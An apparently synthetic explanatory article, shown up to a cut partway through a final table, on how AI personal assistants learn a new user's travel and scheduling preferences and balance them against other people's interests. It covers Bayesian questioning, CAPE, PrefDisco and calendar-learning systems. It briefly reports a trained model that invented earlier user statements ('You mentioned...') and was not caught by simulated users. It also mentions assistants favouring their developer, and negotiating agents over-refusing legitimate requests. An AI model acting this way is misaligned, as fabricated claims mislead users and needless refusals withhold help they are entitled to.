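# How AI Personal Assistants Learn One User's Preferences and Handle Conflicts with Other People's Interests

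## What is an AI personal assistant's task, and whom do its decisions affect?

An AI personal assistant is a computer program that takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out for a particular person, such as booking flights, answering invitations, moving meetings and phoning restaurants. *Interface agents*, a review of early work, describes programs modelled on a human personal assistant and already identifies the time such a program needs to get to know its user as a problem. Products for the general public are recent. In September 2026, OpenAI presented personal agents called "dots", which schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Google's similar service, Tasks in Gemini, was now free in six countries. Tasks can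 also phone businesses, an ability that dates back to Duplex, a 2018 calling system, according to Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, reports that when a warning light came on in Woodward's family minivan, Woodward used Tasks, which phoned two nearby dealerships and found a service appointment that fitted Woodward's calendar.

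*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. Under this definition, an assistant that sends an email its user would never have sent is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. The assistant may choose how to pursue the user's goals but should not set goals of its own.

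### Maya's three requests

Maya, an invented user, set up her assistant this morning. She connected her calendar and her work email, then typed three requests: "Plan my two-day trip to Boston next month," "Sort out the clash on Thursday at two," and "Book dinner for four on my first night in Boston."

The assistant has very little to work with. It has no information about whether Maya would take a six o'clock flight to save $150, whether her employer caps hotel rates, or whether street noise keeps her awake. Her calendar shows that Thursday's call with Daniel, who works for a supplier, clashes with a budget review with her manager and three others. It does not show which of the two Maya could miss, or that Daniel has already moved the call once to suit her. The dinner request doesn't specify the food, the price, the time, or whether Maya is one of the four diners.

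Gabriel and colleagues describe a nearly identical dinner booking. A user wants a table for the evening. The assistant recognizes that it needs more information, asks about cuisine, location and timing, checks the calendar for conflicts, searches the web, reviews the options with the user and fills in the restaurant's booking form. Their example mentions no other diners, but Maya's dinner includes three, and one of them, Priya, mentioned a nut allergy in an email last spring. A bad choice of restaurant would affect Priya before it affected Maya. The restaurant also holds a table and loses money if nobody comes. On Thursday, moving the review would disrupt four people's afternoons, while moving the call would disrupt Daniel's. The assistant's decisions also affect Maya's employer, which pays for the trip.

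None of these people chose the assistant. Businesses have some ways to object, while Daniel can only decline to answer. Steele reports that Gemini identifies itself as an AI on the phone and that a business can opt out of such calls. Steele also reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's assistant Muse from shopping on its site and that United Airlines restricts AI agents on its platform.

### Agents, principals and preferences

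Such an assistant is built around a language model, which Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes as a very large neural network trained to predict the next word in a sequence. Developers train it further to follow instructions and connect it to tools, which are software through which it can act, such as a calendar, a browser or a phone line. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word "agent" for the model and its surrounding software together.

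"Agent" has different meanings in AI research and in law. In AI research, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat, whether or not it acts for somebody else. A legal agent acts for another person, called the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains agency as one person's authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) starts from the American Law Institute's definition, in which both sides consent and the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An AI agent gets its permissions in ordinary sentences rather than the precise access rules used for other software, so an instruction like "sort out the clash" leaves it unclear whether the assistant may write to Daniel.

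Maya is the principal, the person the assistant acts for. Everyone else the assistant's decisions affect is a third party. A counterparty is a third party, or that person's own assistant, with whom the assistant negotiates or arranges something. Daniel also becomes a counterparty once the assistant contacts him to find a new time. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that counterparties are new to most AI agents, which developers have built for a setting with one human. An agent in that setting is right to help whoever it is talking to, but helping a counterparty can mean giving away the principal's position.

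The remaining terms come from economics. A preference is a ranking of options, as when Maya would rather have one flight than another. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person, so that a program can compare options. Since the assistant is unsure what Maya likes, it can only use expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ p(t) · U(a, t), where a is an option, t is a kind of traveller Maya may be, and p(t) is the probability that she is that kind.

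Suppose the assistant puts the chance that Maya hates early mornings at 60%. If she does, the 6:00 flight is worth 2 to her and the 9:30 flight is worth 8. If she doesn't, the early flight is worth 9, because it is cheap and leaves the afternoon free, and the later one is worth 5. The early flight's expected utility is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8, and the later flight's is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, so the assistant should book the later one. Then Maya remarks that she is usually up at five. If that lowers the assistant's estimate to 10%, the expected utilities become 8.3 for the early flight and 5.3 for the later one, so it should book the early flight, even though the flights haven't changed.

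### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave this learning problem its classic statement in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles, which in substance are these:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
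3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, but outside such artificial settings people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. If the cheapest flight involves two changes and a night in an airport, an assistant that takes "find the cheapest flight" as Maya's whole objective will book it, and will have met that objective.

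Asking Maya a question is useful only because of the second principle. If the assistant could never learn more about her, it could average over its uncertainty once and act on the result. Russell argues that this fails when more evidence can still arrive, as it did when she mentioned getting up at five. The third principle uses "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, commands, requests, permissions and inaction. If Maya leaves a proposed itinerary unanswered for two days, that is also evidence, though it is hard to interpret. People also make mistakes. In Russell's example, a chess player loses a game through a blunder, and a naive observer would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

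Two features of Russell's principles matter for the other people Maya's assistant affects. Economists worry that an employee's own interests may conflict with the employer's, but Russell sets this worry aside because the machine has no interests. A commercial assistant's maker does have interests, though, and Gabriel and colleagues count favouring the developer at the user's expense among the ways an assistant can go wrong. The first principle also refers to human preferences without specifying whose. Russell lists as an open research question how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person.

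### The single-user assumption

Developers of today's assistants have mostly designed them, by default, to serve one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this default the single-user assumption, meaning that the assistant's information and authority centre on one primary user. The assumption starts in the basic design of the technology. The format in which a language model receives a conversation typically has one slot for human input, labelled "user", whoever is speaking. Training commonly reduces people's feedback to a single score, without separately recording what different people want.

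Chen and colleagues studied what happens when such an assistant comes to involve other people. They searched five research databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and kept 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026. From these they extracted 118 "risk instances", the smallest traceable cases in which an assistant built around one user came to involve somebody else and an identifiable risk followed. They found five pathways by which other people become involved.

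The most common pathway is sharing an assistant, which appears in 32 of the studies. For example, a family uses one account, or the people in a house give orders to the same assistant but want different room temperatures. In the second pathway, which appears in 18 studies, the assistant serves one person but deals with others on that person's behalf, as when Maya's assistant writes to Daniel or to Daniel's assistant. In the third, which only three studies cover, the people affected cannot see that they are connected. Two strangers use the same app in separate sessions, but the app stores their recent data together without distinguishing between them, so Maya's travel plans could appear in a stranger's session.

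In the last two pathways, the other person never interacts with an assistant. In one, an email in Maya's inbox mentions Priya's allergy, so an assistant that reads the inbox holds medical information about Priya (six studies). In the other, the assistant takes notes through Maya's laptop microphone and picks up the conversation at the next desk (nine studies).

Chen and colleagues sort the 118 instances by what goes wrong.

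| What goes wrong | Risk instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about one person reaches another | 52 | Someone queries a shared voice assistant and hears what an earlier user told it in confidence |
| The assistant obeys the wrong person or exceeds its authority | 21 | A counterparty presses a negotiating agent until it reveals its principal's limit |
| The assistant confuses speakers or talks out of turn | 20 | A bystander's remark changes the user's request |
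| A joint plan fails | 17 | A scheduling agent commits to a time before everyone has confirmed that they are free |
| Relationships or surroundings suffer | 8 | People who share an account read each other's prompts and quarrel over them |

These counts measure what researchers have written about. Privacy has the highest count, but that does not mean a leak is more likely than a botched group booking in ordinary use. Only five instances came from travel planning and booking. For 94 of the 118 instances, the study produced its own evidence, such as an experiment or interviews, and the other 24 rest on argument. Chen and colleagues also included only studies that described a risk, so their review cannot show whether people around the user gain or lose on balance.

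Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the instances of risk (27%). They had only proposed one for another 70, and Chen and colleagues found none for the other 16. The tested responses mostly address identity, privacy and permission. Some systems recognise who is speaking and keep a separate profile for each person, or filter out bystanders' voices before the model processes them. Others keep private memory apart from shared memory, or weigh the recipient and the purpose before disclosing anything. Responses for delegated action include records of who authorised what, extra approval before consequential steps, and instructions that a negotiating agent stay on its principal's side, though such instructions can make the agent refuse legitimate requests.

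Joint planning has far fewer tested methods. In the only one, an assistant notices that it lacks some context and asks another participant's assistant for it. Chen and colleagues found no method shown to turn several people's preferences into a workable and fair final plan. Their evidence includes GroupTravelBench, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. On its group trips, agents only partly recovered the travellers' preferences, broke constraints the group had set and served some travellers worse than others. No one had shown a control that reliably stops an invalid approval from leading to a real booking, or measured the burden on colleagues who must answer an assistant's questions. Maya's dinner and her Thursday clash both fall in this little-studied area.

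### Two problems in one decision

Maya's requests raise two problems. First, the assistant must learn what Maya wants, which is a problem of evidence. Whether she minds early flights is a matter of fact, and the assistant can find out by asking a good question. Second, it must decide what Daniel, Priya and the others are owed. Evidence helps here too, since the assistant knows even less about Daniel than about Maya, but even complete information about both would not determine how much Daniel's inconvenience should count against Maya's convenience.

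Suppose the assistant has decided to move Daniel's call and has found two free times. Thursday at five is worth 7 to Maya and −4 to Daniel, because it cuts into his evening. Friday at nine is worth 5 to Maya and −1 to Daniel. If the assistant considers only Maya's interests, Thursday is better, by 7 to 5. If it also counts Daniel's loss in full, Friday is better, by 4 to 3.

But the 5 is a guess, so the assistant asks Maya, who answers that Friday morning suits her just as well. Friday is now worth 7 to her, the same as Thursday, and it is better for Daniel, so their interests no longer conflict. If she had answered that she boards a plane on Friday at half past nine, Friday might be worth 1, and Thursday would be the better choice whether or not the assistant counted Daniel's loss. What the assistant learns about Maya can thus decide whether her interests conflict with Daniel's. It can also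 change how the assistant should interpret her numbers. If Maya likes Daniel and would hate to spoil his evening, her 7 already includes part of his loss, and subtracting his full loss would count that part twice.

If the questions don't resolve the conflict, the assistant still has to propose one time to Daniel. Gabriel and colleagues observe that the idea of an assistant allows some partiality towards its user, so strict impartiality may not be the right standard, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to strike the balance. But proposing a time means striking some balance between the user's interests and Daniel's, and if the developers never considered Daniel, that balance is set by default.

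## How can an assistant learn a new user's preferences from a few questions?

Maya's assistant needs some idea of what is convenient for her before it can weigh her convenience against Daniel's, and on its first morning it has almost no evidence. Researchers call this a cold start, when the assistant has no history of the user, or none relevant to the task. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, point out that it also happens with long-standing users, whenever a task depends on preferences that their earlier tasks never involved. After a year of booking Maya's work trips, her assistant may know her favourite airline but not what she wants from a beach holiday with her parents.

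An assistant that doesn't know a user's preferences still has to book something, so its choice depends on the leanings of its language model. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, using 179 real hotels in New York City. The average price of the chosen rooms ranged from $247 to $393 a night, depending on the model. If Maya asks only for "a hotel in Boston", her bill may depend more on which model her assistant uses than on anything about her.

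An assistant can ask a new user about her preferences, but each question interrupts her. It can therefore ask only a few, and it needs a way to learn as much as possible from each answer.

### Bayes's rule and information gain

Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. The belief before the evidence is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. For a type of user t and an answer e, the rule is

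P(t | e) = P(e | t) × P(t) / P(e)

Here P(t) is the prior, P(e | t) is how often users of that type give that answer, and P(e) is how often users in general give it.

Suppose Maya is equally likely to be a money saver or a time saver. The assistant asks, "Would you take a stop to save $150?" Suppose also that 90% of money savers and 20% of time savers say yes. The overall chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If Maya says yes, the probability that she is a money saver rises from 50% to 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. If she says no, it falls to 11%.

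Her answer also changes the assistant's predictions about choices it never asked about, so a few answers can shape a whole itinerary. Suppose 80% of money savers would take the airport bus rather than a taxi, but only 30% of time savers would. Before the question, the assistant estimated a 55% chance that Maya would take the bus. A yes raises that to 71%, and a no lowers it to 36%.

Not every question does this. Half of money savers and 60% of time savers want an aisle seat, so asking about the seat settles the seat and little else. Information gain expresses the difference as a number. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the use of this measure for choosing experiments to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

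H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit when two types are equally likely, 0.68 bits when the split is 82–18, and 0 when the type is certain. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, weighting each possible answer by its probability. For the stopover question, that is 1 − (0.55 × 0.684 + 0.45 × 0.503), or about 0.40 bits.

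| Question | Money savers who say yes | Time savers who say yes | Chance of "money saver" after yes | After no | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you take a stop to save $150? | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% | 0.40 bits |
| Do you want an aisle seat? | 50% | 60% | 45% | 56% | 0.007 bits |

The stopover question scores more than fifty times as high as the aisle question on this measure. But the score reflects only how much the assistant learns, not whether the knowledge is useful. If every flight to Boston were non-stop, Maya's answer would be just as informative about her type but would not affect which flight to book.

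After each answer, the assistant's updated belief about the user's preferences (the posterior) becomes the prior for the next question. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a flight-recommendation task that works this way. The assistant sees which flight the user liked best in one round, updates its belief, and starts the next round from that belief.

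A language model can write the questions. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model proposes several candidates and a program scores them by expected information gain. A known weakness is that the procedure looks only one question ahead. For example, asking who pays for the trip may reveal little about Maya, but the answer determines whether a question about price is worth asking next.

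### CAPE: learning which preferences go together

The example assumed the 90% and the 20%, but a real system needs a source for such numbers. CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), which Bose and colleagues built, gets them from other users' complete preference profiles.

CAPE deals with how a person wants something explained rather than with what to book. For example, a physical therapist who asks an assistant how to treat lower back pain wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, while a patient with no medical background wants plain, practical advice. Neither is likely to mention this unprompted. CAPE treats each preference as a criterion, such as "conversational tone", which a user rates from 1 to 5 or has no view on. It considers 15 criteria for each task, but a typical user cares about only two to four of them. It works in four steps.

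1. **The offline model.** Before any new user arrives, CAPE learns from the complete profiles how preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations, for instance, often want worked examples too. For each criterion, it fits a linear regression, a formula that predicts the rating as a weighted sum of the ratings on the other 14. The regression also records how uncertain each prediction is.
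2. **The belief update.** When a new user answers a question, CAPE feeds the rating into the formulas, which changes the predictions for all the criteria it hasn't asked about.
3. **The choice of question.** CAPE scores every remaining criterion. One version of the score is the information gain, measured as the expected drop in uncertainty about the other criteria. Another is simply how uncertain CAPE is about the criterion itself.
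4. **The predicted profile.** After five questions, CAPE predicts the user's rating on every criterion, including the ones it never asked about. It passes this profile to a separate language model, which writes the response.

Bose and colleagues also tried a version with a fixed set of user types, like the money savers and time savers above, but the regressions did better.

In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE starts by asking both about conversational tone. One rates it 5 and the other 1, so CAPE next asks the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions. Within five questions, it has found all three things each user cares about.

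Bose and colleagues mainly compared their method with a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which they trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward. The model asked five questions in each conversation, and the reward was a single score for the final response. That score doesn't show which question helped, and with 20 criteria there are more than a million possible sequences of five. A complete profile, by contrast, gives a correct answer for each criterion. The trained model ended up asking different users similar questions. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions.

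Bose and colleagues scored alignment from 0, for a response written without any information about the user, to 100, for one written with the user's full profile. The scores given here are averages over four sets of problems, in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning.

| Method | Questions asked | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Language model instructed to ask about preferences | 5 | 25% |
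| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5% |
| Assume that the user is average | 0 | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8% |

CAPE achieved this with about 12,000 parameters, 29 for each of some 400 criteria. But the comparison with reinforcement learning makes its result look better than it is. A method that asked no questions and assumed every user was average already scored 75.5%, so the five questions added about five points.

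The choice of questions mattered even less. When CAPE picked its questions at random, the responses scored only 0.01 lower on a five-point scale than with the best selection method, and careful selection saved each user about one question. Most of the benefit came from knowing how preferences go together. In Maya's example one question was worth fifty times as much as another, but CAPE's 15 criteria don't seem to have had such differences.

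CAPE's users were also language models, and they answered briefly and consistently, whereas real people contradict themselves and change their minds. Simulated users can also hide a model's faults. In a variant of the reinforcement-learning test where the simulated users gave fuller answers, the model learned to open its questions with "You mentioned..." followed by something the user had never said, and the simulated users accepted this. To build a travel version of CAPE, someone would first have to collect complete profiles of many travellers.

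### When a language model is simply told to ask

A developer without a preference model can instruct the language model to ask about the user's preferences. The small model described above scored 25% with this method. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 21 models of different sizes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study used ten existing sets of problems, from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and 100 invented personas with preferences about how answers should be explained. Each model answered once with no information about the persona, once after a chance to ask up to five questions, and once with the full list of preferences.

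In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), answers given after questioning suited the persona worse than generic answers did. Li and colleagues think the models asked too little and then changed too much, including things that were already fine. The models asked about one and a half questions on average, out of a possible five, and answers were generally better when they asked more. For example, Maya's assistant might ask her one question, learn that she likes to save money, and book her a bed in a hostel.

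The answers also became less accurate, with the models getting 65.2% of the problems right without personalization and 60.1% after asking questions. They got only 61.8% right when they had the full list of preferences from the start, so most of the loss came from adapting the answer rather than from the conversation.

The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Tests from 2026 that are closer to Maya's request still find a similar weakness. *TREK* (2026) compared 15 trip-planning agents, which had to work out a traveller's unstated needs from a description of the person. The strongest agent made almost no errors of other kinds, such as physically impossible schedules, but it missed unstated needs in 54% of the tasks that involved them. *Trip+* (2026), which tested travel planning over several turns of conversation, found that models handled soft preferences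 less well than explicit constraints and often lost track of needs the user had mentioned earlier.

### Training a model to ask

Language models rarely ask for clarification, according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which describes several ways to train them to do it. One is to simulate conversations, score each candidate question by how accurate the final answer is, and train the model to prefer the questions that score well. The model also learns to ask only when it needs to.

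*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Google that works backwards from the answers. It borrows from image generators that learn by adding noise to a picture and then removing it, but uses a user's profile as the picture and missing information as the noise. For Maya, a complete profile might include that she travels for work, has a limited budget, prefers late-morning flights and needs a quiet hotel room.

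A large language model first sorts these entries from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. A program then deletes the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific. When it deletes the quiet room, it saves a training example that pairs the remaining profile with the question "Do you need a quiet room?" It does the same for the flight times, then the budget, until the profile is empty. A smaller model trains on these examples to generate the next question from whatever the profile already contains. Starting with an empty profile, its first question is about the purpose of the trip and its last is about the quiet room. Montazeralghaem and colleagues call these funnel questions.

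Montazeralghaem and colleagues ran their experiment on film preferences. A language model wrote profiles from people's film ratings, and the trained model asked a simulated user up to ten questions to reconstruct each profile. The researchers compared the reconstruction with the original using ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68. The model learned to ask about genre and decade early and about directors and special effects later. It also repeated itself less when the profile it was building included the questions as well as the answers, because "yes" or "no preference" then still made sense a few turns later.

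This trains a model to ask questions in a sensible order, but not necessarily to ask about what matters. An overlap score rewards recovering any part of the profile, while a booking may depend on a single preference. If Maya can't sleep with street noise, a model that follows the funnel and runs out of questions before it reaches the hotel room may book her a noisy one, even if it recovered most of her other preferences.

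### A language model's guess as the prior

CAPE and the Google method both learn from other people's profiles, which a new service doesn't have. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, take the prior from a language model instead. Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people choose, but they can't sensibly state a user's utility for an hour of travel, because utility has no natural unit. So Arcanjo and colleagues ask the model for trade-offs in money, such as how much this traveller would pay to save an hour.

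A formula then converts the trade-offs into predictions about choices. The probability that a user picks option j from a set of options is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_l)

where U is the utility of an option and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose the stop on the way to Boston adds two hours and saves $150, and the language model guesses that Maya would pay $50 to save an hour. The delay then costs her the equivalent of $100, which leaves her $50 better off with the stop. If each dollar counts for 0.02 units of utility, the stop is ahead by 1 unit, and the formula gives a 73% chance that she takes it. If she turns it down, Bayes's rule raises the estimate of what her time is worth.

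Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven sets of real people's choices, including choices of trains, cars, beer and credit cards. Most came from surveys, and one recorded actual trips in London. Before the program had any data on a person's choices, the language model's prior predicted them with accuracy 5 to 40 percentage points higher than a prior with no information.

To measure how useful the language model's guess was, the researchers fitted a standard statistical model to surveys of increasing size and noted when it overtook the guess. By a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, the statistical model needed between about 6 and 40 surveyed people to do so, depending on the dataset. By the share of choices predicted correctly, it needed six people at most, except for beer, where it needed about 65. A travel company that can survey fifty customers therefore has little need for the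 language model's guess.

On most of the datasets, the language model's guess from a description of the task alone was about as useful as one that also used facts about the person. Its guesses seem to reflect how people in general trade time for money much more than how Maya does. The model was also overconfident. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range around each guess, and had to widen those ranges about sixteenfold before the program could learn from a person's choices at a reasonable speed. They eventually ignored the ranges and used the same broad uncertainty for everyone.

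### Users who don't fit the pattern

All of these priors are based on what other people want. This helps Maya if she resembles them, but the objection is that it amounts to stereotyping if she doesn't. Individual differences can be large even in a fairly uniform group. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), 193 people answered questions about which COVID-19 patients should have priority for care, and 128 of them had a combination of preferences that nobody else shared.

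The objection is strongest when the prior comes from demographic facts such as gender, age or race. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that giving language models a demographic profile of the user raised average accuracy in five of seven models, but by making their responses fit a typical member of the group rather than the individual. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports a related trade-off in models that take speech as input. Those that adapted more to the speaker's gender when asked to also tended to stereotype more when gender was irrelevant. The gain from demographic facts can also be small or absent. On the credit-card data in *Agentic-Priors*, where the only personal facts were age, gender and income, the language model's guess was right 62.7% of the time with them and 65.9% without.

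Defenders of priors can reply that the user's own answers soon override a prior. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose that most business travellers are time savers, so the assistant gives Maya only a 10% chance of being a money saver. If she says yes to the stopover, that chance rises to 33%, and a yes to another question that separates the types equally well raises it to 69%. Evidence from real choices also supports the reply. On three of the seven datasets in *Agentic-Priors*, a single observed choice was enough to eliminate the accuracy advantage of the language model's prior over an uninformed one.

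The reply is incomplete, however, because an answer corrects the prior only on the matters it bears on. Suppose Maya likes to save money on flights but can't stand buses. When she said yes to the stopover, the assistant raised its estimate that she would take the airport bus from 55% to 71%. Its prediction got worse, even though she answered truthfully and it applied Bayes's rule correctly, because her dislike of buses sets her apart from other money savers.

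Language models also don't reliably update as Bayes's rule requires. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small open models in scripted conversations. In some, the user stated a gender at the start and then talked about interests that people associate with another, such as a man talking about designing clothes. The study used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which gender the model had attributed to the user. In all three models, stereotyped topics could override what the user had explicitly said. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe detected the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Correcting the models' internal activity largely fixed this when the user had stated a gender, but did not reliably help when the user had not. Larger models may do better, but any model should accept a user's plain statement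 of their gender over a guess based on their interests.

Finally, answers can override a prior only if the assistant asks for them, and a strong prior makes asking look pointless. When the assistant is already 90% sure that Maya is a time saver, the information gain of the stopover question drops from 0.40 bits to about 0.14. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, work out the consequence in a simple model. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes on n features of a task. Each question reveals one feature and costs the user one point, and each wrong guess about the rest costs one point too, so a user's utility is

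U = n − k − B

where k is the number of questions and B the number of wrong guesses.

With three features, a 90% majority, and groups whose members all agree, an assistant that guesses the majority's tastes without asking achieves an average utility of 2.7. Asking one question identifies everyone's group but lowers the average to 2. Not asking is therefore best on average, but it gives the majority everything they want and the minority nothing. With thirty features, the same question is worth asking because it prevents thirty wrong guesses for one user in ten. Maya's trip has many features, so a question about her general habits is more likely to be worth asking than it would be for a single taxi ride.

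Park and colleagues then tested the idea on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with a lower penalty of 0.3 points per question. Four questions gave the highest average utility. When they gave more weight to the people the guesses served worst, the best number rose to nine. With still more weight, it rose to ten, which leaves nothing to guess. People with common tastes gain little from the extra questions, but they have to answer them so that the assistant also gets the order right for everyone else.

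## What can it learn from the user's past choices and corrections?

An assistant with access to Maya's calendar can also learn without asking her, by studying several years of invitations that she accepted, declined or moved. This takes none of her time, but it means keeping a history that involves other people too. The calendar shows what she did but seldom why. If she accepted a 5 p.m. meeting, she may like late meetings, or she may have felt unable to refuse her manager.

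### Early calendar assistants

Researchers have built programs that learn from calendar decisions since the early 1990s. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a program that recorded how its user responded to each invitation, along with 32 details of the situation, such as the meeting's topic and how full the week already was. When a new invitation arrived, the program found the five most similar past situations and predicted the user's response from what the user had done in them, giving closer matches more weight.

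The program also learned from corrections. After a wrong prediction, it explained its reasoning, and the user could reply that it had given too much or too little weight to the topic or to a person involved. Suppose the program predicts that Maya will decline a meeting with Daniel, but she accepts and says the reason is Daniel's importance. The program then raises Daniel's rating, which affects its predictions about every later meeting with him.

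Kozierok and Maes tested the program on several months of invented meeting requests among a professor, her director and six students. The first few predictions were essentially random, but errors then became much rarer. They graphed the results for each simulated user but gave no overall accuracy figure. Even a user with unusual preferences was fairly easy to predict if most of her invitations resembled one another.

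*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes the Calendar Apprentice, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University built. It learned to fill in the details of a meeting, such as its place, length and day of the week. Kozierok and Maes report that it used two competing methods, a neural network and a decision tree (a branching series of tests), and that such learning programs often did better than hand-written rules.

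Oh and Smith (2005) ran two experiments in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*. In the first, a program learned which hours a user liked from the times she proposed, refused and confirmed. In a simulated organization of four people, it arranged meetings almost as well as a program that knew the user's true preferences, and the two differed by less than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the second, a program learned which existing meeting a user would give up to make room for a new one. After 10 to 15 examples, the best versions chose the same meeting as the user more than 90% of the time. But this user was a formula that added up each meeting's features with fixed weights and always gave up the least important meeting, and Maya is unlikely to be so consistent.

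PTIME, an assistant from the research institute SRI International, was tested on real people, with less clear results. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007), in *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, first interviewed managers, researchers and administrative staff about how they schedule meetings. From the interviews and earlier research, they chose seven criteria, including the meeting's length and the other participants' preferences. PTIME gave a weight to each criterion and to each of the 21 pairs, because criteria can interact. For example, Maya might accept an inconvenient hour or a distant room, but not both.

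PTIME set its initial weights from the user's answers to a few questions. For each meeting request, it then offered several possible schedules and learned from the one she picked. It scored a schedule as

score = α × (score from her answers) + (1 − α) × (score from her picks)

and reduced α over time, so that her picks gradually counted for more.

Users found PTIME's suggested schedules reasonable, and one of the first three was usually acceptable. However, Berry and colleagues could not show that weights based on the user's answers worked better than random ones, or that the learned weights approached the user's true preferences. They had few participants and little data, and they suspected that people took the first acceptable schedule instead of comparing them all. Researchers can check what a program has learned in a simulation because they wrote the preferences themselves, but with real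 people they have to infer the preferences from the same sort of behaviour that the program learns from.

### The noisy-choice model

People don't always pick the option that suits them best. They misread invitations or decide in a hurry. The noisy-choice model allows for this by assuming that better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen. It is the formula that *Agentic-Priors* uses, with one more number, β:

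P(j) = exp(β × U_j) / Σ exp(β × U_l)

The probability of choosing option j is proportional to exp(β × U_j), where U_j is the option's utility. The higher β is, the more closely choices follow preferences. Suppose accepting an invitation is worth 1 point more to Maya than declining it. If β is 0, she chooses at random and accepts 50% of the time. If β is 1, she accepts 73% of the time, and if β is 5, she accepts 99% of the time. An assistant that assumes a low β can treat one odd choice as a slip, like the blunder of Russell's chess player.

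Inverse reinforcement learning runs this model backwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it, while the inverse version starts from behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. For Maya, the assistant considers many possible sets of preferences. For each set, it calculates how probable her recorded choices would be, and then applies Bayes's rule:

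P(U | choices) ∝ P(U) × P(choice 1 | U) × P(choice 2 | U) × …

The method can also handle choices that only make sense as part of a plan. Suppose Maya declines three short meetings on Friday afternoon because she wants the whole afternoon for a report, which matters more to her than the meetings. An assistant that considers each refusal separately might conclude that she dislikes short meetings. To find her actual reason, it has to count what a choice makes possible later as part of that choice's utility. Oh and Smith left out such planning and assumed that users choose whatever looks best at the moment.

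The model must also account for which options Maya had. If five o'clock was the only free hour that day, she would have proposed it whatever her preferences, so her proposal isn't evidence that she likes late meetings. Oh and Smith therefore gave a proposed time less weight when the calendar was fuller. When it was 80% full, a proposal counted as a fifth of a vote for that hour.

Doubling every utility and halving β produces the same predictions, so the assistant cannot learn the absolute strength of Maya's preferences from her choices, however many it observes. If it studied both her calendar and Daniel's, it could learn which hours each prefers, but not whether a late meeting bothers Daniel more than it bothers her.

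### How other people distort the evidence

Suppose the assistant thinks Maya is equally likely to like or dislike late meetings. A five o'clock meeting is worth +1 to her if she likes them and −1 if she doesn't, declining is worth 0, and β is 1. She then accepts a five o'clock meeting with a colleague. She would do so 73% of the time if she liked late meetings and 27% of the time if she didn't, so the assistant should now be 73% sure that she likes them.

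If the request came from her manager, the same acceptance is much weaker evidence. Suppose pleasing her manager adds 2 to the utility of accepting. That utility is then 3 or 1 instead of 1 or −1, so she would probably accept either way.

| Who asks | Chance she accepts if she likes late meetings | Chance she accepts if she dislikes them | Belief that she likes them after she accepts | Belief after she declines |
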